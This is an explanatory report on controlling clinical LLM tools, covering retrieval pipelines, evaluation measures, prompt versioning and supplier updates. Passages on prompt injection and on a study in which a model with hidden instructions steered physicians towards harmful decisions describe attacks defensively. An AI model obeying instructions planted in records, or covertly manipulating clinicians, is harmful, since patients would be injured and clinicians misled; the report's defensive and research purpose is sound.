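# Deployment Controls for Large Language Models in Clinical Settings: Checklists for Retrieval-Augmented and Prompt-Based Tools

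## Why do language models in clinics need controls of their own?

A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in response to text. Hospitals and clinics use LLMs to answer clinical questions, summarise patients' records and draft notes and messages. Many of these tools work inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's notes, results, medicines and orders. Some are clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians information or advice for decisions about patients. Hospitals used CDS long before LLMs, much of it alerts and risk scores, and developed their testing and approval practices around that older software.

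US hospitals have adopted generative AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 national survey in which 77% of hospitals reported using generative AI, which produces new text or images, and 69% reported using predictive AI, which includes risk scores. An earlier survey had put the share using generative AI at 32% in 2024. These figures count any hospital that has a tool, however often staff use it.

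The American Medical Association (AMA) article *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* puts AI use among individual doctors at 81% for 2026, but that figure covers AI of every kind. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, breaks down the answers of the nearly 1,700 respondents by task: 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to summarise charts and 19% to draft replies to patients.

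Far fewer studies examine LLMs in real clinical use. Of the 78 studies reviewed in *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026), nine did so, 17 simulated a clinical workflow, and 52 relied on benchmarks or past records.

### Three tools

A doctor can ask a question-answering tool what current guidance recommends for a patient with kidney disease. The tool searches a collection of guidelines or journal articles and writes an answer from what it finds. OpenEvidence, a commercial platform for doctors, draws on the full text of the JAMA journals under a content agreement. O'Reilly reports the company's estimate that 40% of US doctors use it daily.

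*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a chart summariser that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation built for Duke's hospitals in North Carolina. The clinician opens one patient's chart and types a task, such as summarising the admission. Scout searches the notes, laboratory results, medications and reports, then returns a written answer with a citation for each claim. Selecting a citation opens the note or data point behind it. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 users gave Scout 80,465 tasks, and the median answer took about 40 seconds.

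A reply-drafting tool takes a message that a patient has sent through a portal, the secure website where patients see their results and write to the clinic. It drafts a reply, often using parts of the patient's record, for a nurse or doctor to edit and send. Richwine and colleagues found AI for portal messages in 42% of hospitals, and 77% of those hospitals got it solely from the company that makes their EHR. In those cases, the developer, which builds the tool, is a separate organisation from the implementer, which buys, configures and deploys it. The implementer may not know how the developer worded the instructions or which model the tool uses. Duke is both developer and implementer of Scout, but it rents its models from an outside supplier.

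### From prompt to answer

The prompt is the text that goes into an LLM. In a clinical tool, it usually has several parts. The system prompt comes first and contains the deployer's standing instructions, such as what the tool is for and what it must not do. The clinician's question comes after it, and many tools also add passages from the patient's record or a guideline. The software joins these parts into one long text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

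The model then calculates P(next token | all tokens so far), the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next given the text so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. No step in this loop checks whether a statement is true, so the same process can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones.

A prompt-based tool is a general model whose behaviour depends mainly on written instructions, with no retraining. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before the model writes. The system finds relevant documents and puts passages from them into the prompt for the model to use in its answer. OpenEvidence and Scout both base their answers on retrieved text. Retrieval supplies facts that were not in the training text, such as this morning's potassium result or a guideline revised last month,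 and gives the reader something to check the answer against. However, the model still writes token by token and can misstate a passage even when the right one is in its prompt.

### Where an LLM tool departs from a risk score

A score that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days applies a formula to a fixed list of fields and returns one number. The same fields always give the same number unless someone replaces the formula. After a few months, the hospital can count how many patients with high scores and how many with low scores came back. *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* contrasts predictive models, which learn from clinical data to predict a defined outcome, with LLMs, which learn from general text to predict plausible language. It concludes that LLMs need different validation and governance.

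A chart summary is open-ended. It contains many statements, each of which can be right or wrong, so there is no single right answer to score it against. If a summary makes 30 statements, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are correct is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. This figure doesn't account for omissions, which are clinically important facts in the chart that the summary leaves out.

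Evaluators need several measures because each misses some errors. In a randomised trial of Scout in late 2025, evaluators rated accuracy, completeness and relevance separately. A manual review of 187 claims found no fabricated content, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6% (at 95% confidence). Yet Yeh and colleagues recount that in April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that the model occasionally misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the mistake. Duke caught it before any affected text entered a patient's chart.

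A wrong total of this kind is an unsupported claim, which is a statement that is absent from the source text or contradicts it. Some researchers use the related word "hallucination" for both kinds of claim, and *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* applies it to any output that sounds plausible but is factually wrong. Others use it only for claims that are absent from the source, so their counts could miss a misread dose. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the term is defined. Grounding, which means tying the answer to retrieved documents, is the most direct control for open-ended output because it gives a checker a source for each statement.

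**A model can give different answers to the same question.** The software that runs a model commonly picks each token at random, weighted by the calculated probabilities, so two runs on the same chart can diverge at one word and produce different answers. Deployers can reduce this randomness, but small differences in wording can also change the output. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2025) cites studies in which changing the format, or the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, shifted the output even though the meaning stayed the same. Clinicians vary their wording a great deal. Scout's 80,465 tasks came with 46,485 distinct prompts, far more than Duke could have tested one by one.

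Prompt management addresses this variability. The organisation treats the instructions like program code, with an owner and a record of versions, and tests each version on a reference set, a collection of cases with answers agreed by clinicians. A single run is weak evidence because the results may differ the next time, so repeated runs are worthwhile. Duke fixed the dose problem by changing the instructions. Staff rewrote the task to require copying medication information word for word and to forbid dose calculations, and later added the same rule to Scout's system prompt, where it applied to every user.

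**Suppliers can change a model after a hospital has tested it.** Most hospitals do not run the LLM themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how suppliers update a hosted model's weights (the numbers set in training), its safety policies or the systems around it while the connection that customers use stays the same. It cites a measurement of OpenAI's GPT-4, in which the share of generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 with no change of version. This result concerns programming and an old model, so it doesn't estimate the effect in a clinic, but it does show that test results can be out of date within three months.

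Users often get no notice of such changes, according to *Silent Updates* (2026), and the model described in compliance documents may no longer be the one in service. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that traditional validation of clinical AI often assumes a fixed model evaluated once, whereas with LLM features the implementing organisation also adjusts prompts and the document collection changes over time. The matching control is to rerun the reference set after every change and hold the change back if the results get worse. A hospital can do this only if it learns of the change, so the contract needs to cover notice from the supplier.

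**Instructions and data in one channel.** A creatinine value entered into a risk score cannot change the score's formula, but an LLM receives the deployer's instructions and the patient's documents as one run of text. The model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A sentence in a referral letter can therefore work as a command. When an attacker exploits this, it is called prompt injection. Defences try to keep such text from steering the model and to limit the damage when it does.

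These controls all leave some wrong outputs in place. Output review is meant to catch them by checking what the model wrote before anyone acts on it. The reviewer can be a clinician or software, such as an LLM judge, which is an LLM that grades or checks another LLM's output. Checklists combine the controls into a set of questions that a hospital must answer before it uses a tool. A named person or committee then uses the answers to decide whether to approve the tool at a release gate, and the tool can't go further without that approval.

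### Security, model errors and people

Comparing software with other software leaves out the people who use it. *Safety and security of large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review in *Nature* by Clusmann and colleagues, considers these users too. *Large Language Models in Medicine*, a summary from the lead author's research centre in Dresden, EKFZ for Digital Health, describes the review's three groups of risk.

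Security risks include tampering with the training data, interference with the model's behaviour, prompt injection, and leaks of patient data from weak IT systems. In the summary's example of prompt injection, a model fails to report a tumour plainly visible in a tissue sample. Other risks are inherent in the model and need no attacker. They include hallucinations and a tendency to fit the answer to what the user seems to expect, which can reinforce a mistaken assumption. The third group of risks comes from the interaction between clinician and tool. A confident answer can lead clinicians to rely too much on the machine's suggestion (automation bias) or strengthen a belief they already held (confirmation bias). Long and complex exchanges can also make the answers less reliable.

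Tests of the model alone cannot measure this last kind of risk. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 members of the public read medical scenarios written by doctors and decided what to do. Those who used an LLM decided no better than those who relied on web searches or their own judgement, although such models excel at standardised tests of medical knowledge. Participants often did not know what information the model needed, and its replies mixed good advice with bad. Clinicians may well do better, but the trial still gives hospitals good reason to test the tool together with its users.

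The groups can help divide the work among a security team, the clinicians who test outputs and the people who design training. A single incident may involve more than one group. For example, an injected instruction can make the tool miss a tumour, and a clinician who trusts the tool too much can then let the error through. The Dresden summary also warns of shadow use, in which staff use LLMs informally, often without official safeguards. A release gate cannot control a tool that the hospital does not know its staff are using.

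### Drafting, advising and acting

How strict the controls should be depends partly on what the tool is allowed to do. Ye and colleagues define four levels of autonomy and specify the evidence needed for each.

| Level | What the tool may do | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, inform | Explain medical matters in general, with no advice on a patient | Say what an MRI scan is | Accuracy, completeness, readability |
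| L1, transform and aggregate | Extract, restructure and summarise information | List the medicines in a discharge note | Traceability to the source, coverage of key facts |
| L2, decision support | Recommend something for a particular patient, but take no action | Judge whether an MRI scan is appropriate | Consistent reasoning, confidence that matches accuracy, safety |
| L3, supervised agent | Plan and prepare actions in clinical systems for a clinician to approve | Gather earlier results, draft an order and queue it for sign-off | Correct use of other software, a full audit trail |

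Most drafting tools belong at L1, advisory tools at L2, and tools that act at L3. Each level has the problems of the levels below it and adds new ones. For example, a tool that queues orders can still hallucinate, and it can also send a wrong command to the EHR.

The three example tools show that a product may not fit neatly into one level. A guideline tool is at L0 when the questions are general but at L2 when a doctor asks what to do for a particular patient. Scout does not recommend treatment, which suggests L1, but 14.7% of its tasks involved evaluating or deriving something from the chart, and some requests of that kind come close to asking for advice. Ye and colleagues place explanations tailored to an individual patient at L2 because they require reasoning about that patient's situation, so a drafted reply to a patient can be L2 even though it looks like clerical work. Implementers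 therefore have to check what staff ask a tool to do as well as how the supplier describes it.

The scale ranks tools by the actions they may take, but even a tool at a low level can do harm by writing a wrong sentence. The faulty dose totals at Duke came from a discharge summary, and writing one is drafting work.

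## How does grounding answers in documents work, and how much does it help?

Grounding lets a clinician check each statement against a source, but only if the right document reaches the model and the model uses it properly. A RAG system has several steps, and the answer can look normal even if one of them fails. Before anyone asks a question, staff choose the sources, and software splits them into passages and indexes them. For each question, the system then searches the index, ranks the results, assembles a prompt, writes the answer and adds citations.

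### Preparing the documents

A RAG tool can accurately report a guideline that is out of date. *Ethical Imperatives for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Clinical Nursing*, a 2026 viewpoint article by Tu, Shi and colleagues, gives the example of a nurse who uses a RAG tool to check how to prevent pressure injuries. The tool retrieves the 2014 edition of an international guideline, which recommends turning the patient every two hours on a standard foam surface. The 2025 edition puts more weight on individual schedules, alternating-pressure mattresses and closer monitoring of high-risk patients. The nurse follows the old recommendation and misses the early signs of a deep tissue injury.

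The control is ordinary document management. Each source needs a named owner, a version, an approval date and an expiry date. When a new edition appears, the owner has to remove the old one from both the document library and the search index, because the index holds its own copy. The expiry date helps when the owner forgets, because the software stops retrieving the document after that date until someone renews it. The owner needs a warning beforehand, or a guideline that is still valid will drop out of the answers.

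With a commercial tool, the developer makes most of these choices. *ClinicalKey AI*, an entry in the Coalition for Health AI's public registry, describes a question-answering tool from Elsevier that draws on the publisher's own journals, clinical overviews and drug monographs. According to the entry, answers may not reflect recent literature that is not yet in the collection. An implementer should therefore ask how long a new guideline takes to reach the index.

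A hospital's antibiotic policy may differ from national guidance because local bacteria are resistant to different drugs. If the collection contains both documents, someone has to decide which takes precedence and label them so that the answer can show which one it follows. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, reviewed 157 healthcare RAG studies in 2026 and found that only nine had tested how tools handle such conflicts.

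Most guidelines and charts are too long to search as single units, so the software splits them into passages. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) split a therapy guideline into passages of 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by half, while *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) used overlapping passages of 128 tokens for hospital notes. Shorter passages make the search more precise but lose context. A split can leave a drug's dose in one passage and the exception for kidney failure in the next, and the search may find only the dose. Overlap reduces this risk. It also helps to split at headings, keep tables whole and attach the document's title, date and section heading to every passage.

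Indexing makes the passages searchable. In dense retrieval, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software later converts the question in the same way and compares the two, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Sparse retrieval, the older method, matches words and gives rare ones more weight. Dense retrieval is by far the most common method in medical research. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 251 studies. Of those that described their retrieval method, 84% used dense retrieval, 5% used sparse retrieval and 11% used a hybrid of the two.

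Word matching does not connect "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", while a vector search can rank a passage about a similar drug above one about the drug in question. A hybrid search reduces both problems. Yang and colleagues also warn that developers train most embedding models mainly on English text, which can make searches less accurate in other languages. Before release, the implementer can run test searches in the language and abbreviations that its staff use. It should also check the index against the list of approved documents, since a scanned PDF with no readable text may be missing without anyone noticing.

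### From question to cited answer

A clinician's question often makes a poor search query because it is too short or full of irrelevant details. Many systems therefore rewrite it before searching. ClinicalKey AI, for instance, interprets and expands the question first.

When the collection holds patient records, the search also has to enforce access rights. Two patients with the same disease have similar notes, so a search by similarity alone could easily return the wrong patient's notes. The software should first restrict the search to the parts of the open chart that the user is allowed to see, and only then compare vectors. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore other patients' notes is a much weaker control, because those notes are already in the model's input.

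The software ranks the results and keeps the top k passages, where the developer sets k. A small k may exclude the relevant passage, while a large k fills the prompt with irrelevant text. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts judged the search results for 200 questions. The top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of patients' questions and 82% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For 25% of the patients' questions and 37% of the exam-style ones, none of the top 16 passages was relevant. One remedy is a reranker, a second model that estimates relevance more precisely by processing the question and each passage together. Another is a filter that discards passages below a set standard.

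Next, the software puts the remaining passages into the prompt. Models tend to perform worse when the relevant fact is in the middle of a long text, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle", which is a reason to include only a few passages. Each passage should be labelled with its title, date and an identifier. Without dates, the model cannot distinguish an old potassium result from a new one. Retrieved documents can also contain hidden instructions, which need separate defences.

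If the retrieved passages do not contain the answer, the model may supply one from its training and word it as confidently as an answer drawn from the passages. The usual control is to let the tool decline to answer. A similarity search returns a set number of passages however poor the match, so the software needs a minimum score or a separate relevance check. The system prompt also has to tell the model to report when it finds no suitable source. Testers can check this by asking questions whose answers they have left out of the collection.

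The last step is citation, where the model may cite a real passage that does not support the statement or a source that does not exist. Kim and colleagues found many untraceable references even though the models had passages to cite. Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B drew 37.8% of its references from outside the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not confirm 77.2% of those online, so roughly 29% of all its references were untraceable. The same calculation gives about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

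Software can block invented references by accepting only the identifiers of passages it retrieved. Checking that a passage supports the statement is harder. ClinicalKey AI lets the clinician expand a citation to see the passage behind it, which makes a manual check quick. The registry entry also lists a citation validation step but does not explain what it checks, so an implementer should ask.

### Measuring each step

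An overall accuracy score can't show which step went wrong. Of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only 47 tested retrieval separately, and 116 didn't check whether the evidence supported the output. Five measures help with these checks.

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at k | Relevant passages in the top k ÷ relevant passages in the whole collection | Whether the model used them |
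| Coverage at k | Essential facts that at least one of the top k passages supports ÷ all essential facts | Whether the model used them |
| Faithfulness | Supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer | Omissions, and errors in the source |
| Citation precision | Citations that support the statement they follow ÷ all citations | Statements with no citation |
| Citation recall | Statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a source | Useless extra citations |

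Recall at k is a standard measure in search research, but it requires someone to identify every relevant passage in the collection. Coverage, which Kim and colleagues used, is often more practical for a hospital. Clinicians list the facts a good answer must contain, then check whether the search found support for each. Coverage also avoids rewarding repetition, because five passages that give the same starting dose count five times towards recall but only once towards coverage.

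An answer can be faithful to its source documents and still be wrong. The advice in the pressure-injury example was faithful to the 2014 guideline but out of date. A model can also add a correct fact that none of its passages contains, which makes the answer unfaithful but true. Zhao and colleagues found that studies often use "grounding", "faithfulness" and "hallucination" with overlapping meanings, so a supplier's faithfulness score means little without the formula and whether assessors checked whole answers or individual claims. Scoring whole answers can miss a single unsupported dose that checking each claim would catch.

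This example uses invented figures to show how errors at different steps combine. Suppose a hospital tests a tool on questions whose answers need 100 essential facts in total. The search finds a supporting passage for 80 of them.

| | Facts needed | Stated correctly | Stated wrongly | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage found | 80 | 72 | 4 | 4 |
| Passage missed | 20 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 8 | 10 |

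The tool makes 90 claims, and 82 of them (91%) are correct. But the passages support only 72 of the 90, so faithfulness is 80%. A clinician who opens the sources will find no support for ten of the correct claims.

Perfecting either retrieval or the model's use of retrieved passages, but not both, would still leave 10 of the 100 facts wrong or missing. With perfect retrieval, the results for all 100 facts would match the rates in the first row, with 90 correct, 5 wrong and 5 left out. If the search stayed the same but the model used every retrieved passage perfectly, 90 facts would again be correct, with 4 wrong and 6 left out.

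If the tool declined to answer whenever it had no passage, wrong statements would fall from 8 to 4 and faithfulness would rise to 72/76, or 95%, but it would also withhold ten correct facts. Most hospitals would probably accept that loss when the question is about a drug dose.

### How accurate are the finished answers?

*Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare* describes Elsevier's evaluation of ClinicalKey AI, a commercial tool of this kind. The evaluators drew 633 questions from user logs, a benchmark and clinical experts, and the tool produced usable answers to 614 of them. Forty-one board-certified physicians and pharmacists completed ratings of 426 question-and-answer pairs. They judged 95.5% of the answers correct and 94.4% helpful, and judged that the tool had interpreted the question correctly in 98.6% of cases.

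Completeness was lower, at 90.9%, according to Elsevier's article *AI evaluation in clinical decision support*. That means roughly 39 answers fell short on completeness, compared with about 19 on correctness. Unlike a wrong statement, an omission has no citation that a clinician can check.

In *AI evaluation in clinical decision support*, two clinicians rated each answer independently and settled disagreements by a modified Delphi method, a structured procedure for reaching consensus. They found potentially harmful content in two of 426 answers (0.47%), assuming someone acted directly on the answer. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7% (at 95% confidence).

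These are good results, but the developer ran the evaluation itself, and 188 of the usable answers have no completed rating. The ratings also date from the last quarter of 2024, whereas the registry lists the release date as March 2026, so a hospital buying the tool now should ask for newer ratings. The published figures don't include a comparison group, so they don't show how much of the accuracy came from retrieval. Measuring that would require testing the same model on the same questions without retrieval.

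### Does retrieval reduce errors?

Yang and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues that pooled 20 studies and found that RAG improved performance, with an odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). At that odds ratio, a model that gets 70% of answers right without retrieval would get about 76% right with it.

Older benchmark results also show a benefit from retrieval. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation on multiple-choice questions from five medical test sets. Retrieval raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 73.4% to 80.0% and that of the weaker GPT-3.5 from 60.7% to 71.6%. The improvement was clear on two of the five sets and smaller on the rest.

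Kim and colleagues found the opposite in a much more detailed evaluation. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answer 100 real patient questions and 100 exam-style cases, each with and without retrieval. The retrieval set-up was typical of published research, with a popular biomedical search model and a broad collection that included PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and textbooks. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the passages, citations and answers.

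Retrieval was poor. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and the 16 passages supported just 33% of the facts that a correct answer needed. The models also used the retrieved passages poorly. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages in its prompt and Llama 28%, and both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. This may somewhat overstate the citation problem, because the experts counted a passage as relevant only if it supported an essential fact, and other passages could still have supported minor points in the answer.

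With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68% to 62%. Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Measured by individual statements, the drop was under two percentage points for both models. GPT-4o's drop from 68% to 62% amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about what counted as factual (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). But each expert rated all the versions of an answer to a given question, so the comparison is more reliable than the absolute scores. The evidence that retrieval did harm is fairly weak, but there is no sign that this standard set-up helped.

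The averages combine cases where retrieval helped with cases where it hurt. When GPT-4o cited a passage that supported an essential fact, it covered 71.7% of such facts, against 68.2% for the same facts without retrieval. When the passage was in the prompt but the model didn't cite it, coverage fell from 65.3% to 60.6%. When the search found nothing useful, Llama's coverage fell from 51.3% to 44.8%. Irrelevant text seems to distract a model from facts it would have included without retrieval, an effect the invented example leaves out.

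Kim and colleagues then tested two changes on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained a filter on the experts' relevance judgements to remove irrelevant passages, and they used the model's first answer as a new search query. Neither change helped consistently on its own, but together they raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points over the same model without retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two harder sets and nothing on the three where it already scored well. These are the best results from six values of k, so a hospital that fixes k in advance can expect somewhat smaller gains.

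### When the right passage is not enough

Better search cannot fix errors that a model makes even when it has the correct text. CARE-RAG tests for these errors with guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder that follows a set manual. Potluri and colleagues compared 20 models on 99 test cases, which pair each of 33 questions with three kinds of context: the right passages, the right passages mixed with misleading ones, and only wrong passages.

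Models still made errors when given the right passages. Most answered every multiple-choice question correctly but did worse on yes/no questions about the guideline's core rules. GPT-4o, for example, scored 100% on the multiple-choice questions and 70% on the yes/no questions. No model got every reasoning question right. Many wrongly accepted that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. The therapist typically gives no specific feedback, but can comment on things like how long the patient wrote.

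The two clinicians who reviewed the answers called this a grey area and thought that a model might fail the test question yet behave properly in a session. The test also has only ten yes/no questions, so one answer can move a score by ten points. Some of the reported scores, such as 87.5%, are impossible with ten questions, so the models may not all have answered the same set. The main table doesn't separate the three kinds of context, so it's hard to tell how often models failed when given only the right passages. CARE-RAG shows that such failures occur, but not how often a hospital should expect them.

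Implementers should include questions in the reference set that require applying a rule as well as finding it, because a tool may quote a dose limit correctly and still misapply it to a patient whose kidney function is just below the threshold.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the explanation is how accurate the model already is without retrieval. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple-choice questions*, a meta-analysis of 41 articles, found pooled accuracy of 59% for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and 90% for OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to o1. A model that scores 90% has little to gain from retrieved text, and irrelevant passages can still lower its score. *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, a study in rheumatology, found that small models benefited most consistently. But model size can't fully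 explain the difference, since the small Llama model also did worse with standard retrieval on the full exam set from which Kim and colleagues drew their questions.

The quality of retrieval matters at least as much. On one exam set, the same Llama model scored 67.2% with no retrieval, 66.0% with 16 passages from a standard search, and 76.2% with 16 passages after both repairs. Studies that label all of these retrieval setups "RAG" are comparing quite different systems.

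Pooled results are harder to attribute to retrieval when the categories are broad. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* found that augmented systems put the correct diagnosis first in 52.5% of cases, against 35.4% for LLMs alone. "Augmented" covers retrieval, fine-tuning (further training of the model) and multi-step agents, so the gain can't be attributed to retrieval alone. The results also varied widely between studies. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance, was 99.6%.

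How much grounding helps also depends on the type of question. Most of these comparisons test general medical knowledge, much of which is already in the model's training data. A hospital's own protocol and a patient's potassium result from this morning are not, so the tool has to be given them, and the useful comparison is between ways of supplying them. Researchers have studied this case much less. Only 21 of the 157 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review retrieved from health records, and just three involved real-world deployment or monitoring afterwards.

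A hospital can learn much about how retrieval affects its own tool by running the reference set twice, with retrieval on and off. For questions about general medicine, the answers should be clearly better with retrieval, or at least equally accurate and easier to check. If they are worse, staff can use the measures of search quality and faithfulness to help find the cause.

### Retrieval or the whole record?

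LLMs can now take in very long prompts, so a chart summariser could skip the search and put the patient's whole record into the prompt. This removes one source of omissions, because a search can miss relevant notes. It also costs more to run, and some charts are still too long to fit. Myers and colleagues cite a study in which nearly one in five emergency patients arrived with a chart of more than 200,000 words.

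The comparison used real hospital stays of at least a week, with 200 stays for each task. One task was to list the patient's scans and X-rays. Another was to list the antibiotics for the current infection with their dates, as an infectious disease specialist would. Three models received either the most recent notes (up to about 8,000 tokens), 60 retrieved passages of roughly the same total length, or as much of the stay's record as would fit in 128,000 tokens. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the share of listed items that were right and R (recall) is the share of true items that the model listed.

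| Task and model | Recent notes, 8,000 tokens | 60 retrieved passages | Up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans: GPT-4o-mini | 18.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 |
| Scans: o4-mini | 22.2 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Scans: DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3 | 75.3 | 77.1 |
| Antibiotic names: GPT-4o-mini | 66.3 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| Antibiotic names: o4-mini | 67.1 | 80.1 | 77.5 |
| Antibiotic names: DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | 77.9 | 73.2 |

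Retrieval came within four points of the long prompt on scans and beat it on antibiotic names, using about a sixteenth of the text. Raising the text limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens made two of the three models less accurate on antibiotic dates. On a third task, picking out the key diagnoses, the method made little difference, and no score went above 45.

The two methods performed similarly, but both missed a lot. With the long prompt, the models found between 60% and 71% of the scans, and with 60 passages between 57% and 67%. With only 20 passages, the search missed relevant information for 32% of the antibiotics. For 22% of the antibiotics, the notes lacked some of the information needed for the correct name and dates, most often because the patient had come from another hospital, and neither method can recover missing information. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may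 well use long prompts better, so a hospital should repeat the comparison with the model it plans to use.

Whether to use retrieval or supply all the notes depends on the task. Retrieval suits a narrow question, such as when a patient last had a chest scan. The case for supplying all the notes, if they fit in the context window, is stronger for a summary of an admission, where an omission may matter more than the running cost. Some tasks need neither. For example, a hospital that wants a complete list of scans can directly query the EHR's table of procedures, which is where Myers and colleagues got the correct answers for the scan task.

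## What has to be controlled when the tool is mainly a prompt?

After retrieval selects the documents the model receives, the rest of the prompt determines how the model uses them. In many clinical tools, the prompt is the only part written specifically for clinical work.

### From a general model to a clinical tool

Developers usually build such a tool from a system prompt, a template and selected patient data. The template sets the output's format, such as the headings of a clinic note, and software adds each patient's data. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside tool of this kind. Its software puts every number the model should mention into the prompt, and the instructions forbid the model to add anything else. The model then writes three sentences about the patient.

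Each part of the prompt can cause errors. An instruction to include "relevant" history leaves a clinical decision to the model. A heading for allergies can lead the model to write "none known" when nobody asked the patient. The software may insert a weight from an earlier admission or a dose without its unit, and someone who reads only the system prompt won't see the mistake. Version control therefore has to cover the instructions, the template, and the code that selects the data.

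Instructions alone can make the same model helpful or dangerous. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians used an AI model to help them decide on diagnosis and treatment in neurocritical care cases. The model had hidden instructions to guide them towards correct options in one condition and harmful ones in the other. The physicians made harmful decisions at 2% of the targeted decision points in the first condition and 49% in the second. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision in the second condition, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI.

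The researchers wrote the harmful instructions on purpose, so the result doesn't estimate how much damage a careless edit would do. But a hospital can't count on users to notice a bad prompt, which is a good reason to restrict who can change it.

### Keeping versions of a prompt

Anyone with access can edit a prompt in a minute, without programming skills, and the edit affects every answer from then on. The tool needs an owner who approves each change and is responsible for the results. For a chart summariser, the owner should have clinical knowledge or work closely with someone who has it, since much of the prompt concerns what a clinician needs to know.

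Each version of the prompt needs a number, and the software should store that number with every output. If staff discover a fault in version 2.3 a month later, they can then find the notes the tool wrote with it.

The record should include the exact model and its settings. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers report the model version, configuration and date. Hospitals need the same details because testing a prompt with one model doesn't show that it works with another.

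An entry for one version might look like this (all details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Discharge summary 2.4, replaces 2.3 |
| Owner | Clinical lead for discharge documentation |
| Change | Copy doses word for word and do not add them up |
| Model and settings | Supplier's dated model name, temperature 0, maximum length 800 tokens |
| Test | 60 reference cases, five runs each |
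| Result | Dose errors in 0 of 300 summaries (2.3: 7); major omissions in 21 (2.3: 19) |
| Decision | Approved by the owner and the medication safety pharmacist |
| Way back | Version 2.3, with the same model |

The test covers omissions as well as dose errors because a change that fixes one problem can cause another. The small rise in omissions here may be due to chance, but the owner should check whether the new rule makes the model leave out medicines.

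The prompt should not contain anything that must stay secret. Users have often got models to repeat their instructions, so a password or access key in the prompt could turn up in an answer. Real patient notes used as examples carry a similar risk, because the software sends them to the model with every request.

Staff should be able to return to the previous version quickly, which requires the old instructions, template, data selection, settings and model. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, staff can't restore the combination that passed the tests. The hospital then needs a plan for working without the tool until it has tested a new combination.

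An implementer that can't see a commercial tool's system prompt can still ask for version numbers, notice of changes and test results for each version. It can also manage the parts it controls, such as local templates and saved tasks that many clinicians share.

### Testing one revision against the next

Revisions that look sensible can make a tool worse. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments, most of them with successive versions of prompts and workflows. In each experiment, a tool using OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote notes for 25 medical consultations, mostly mock primary care ones. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

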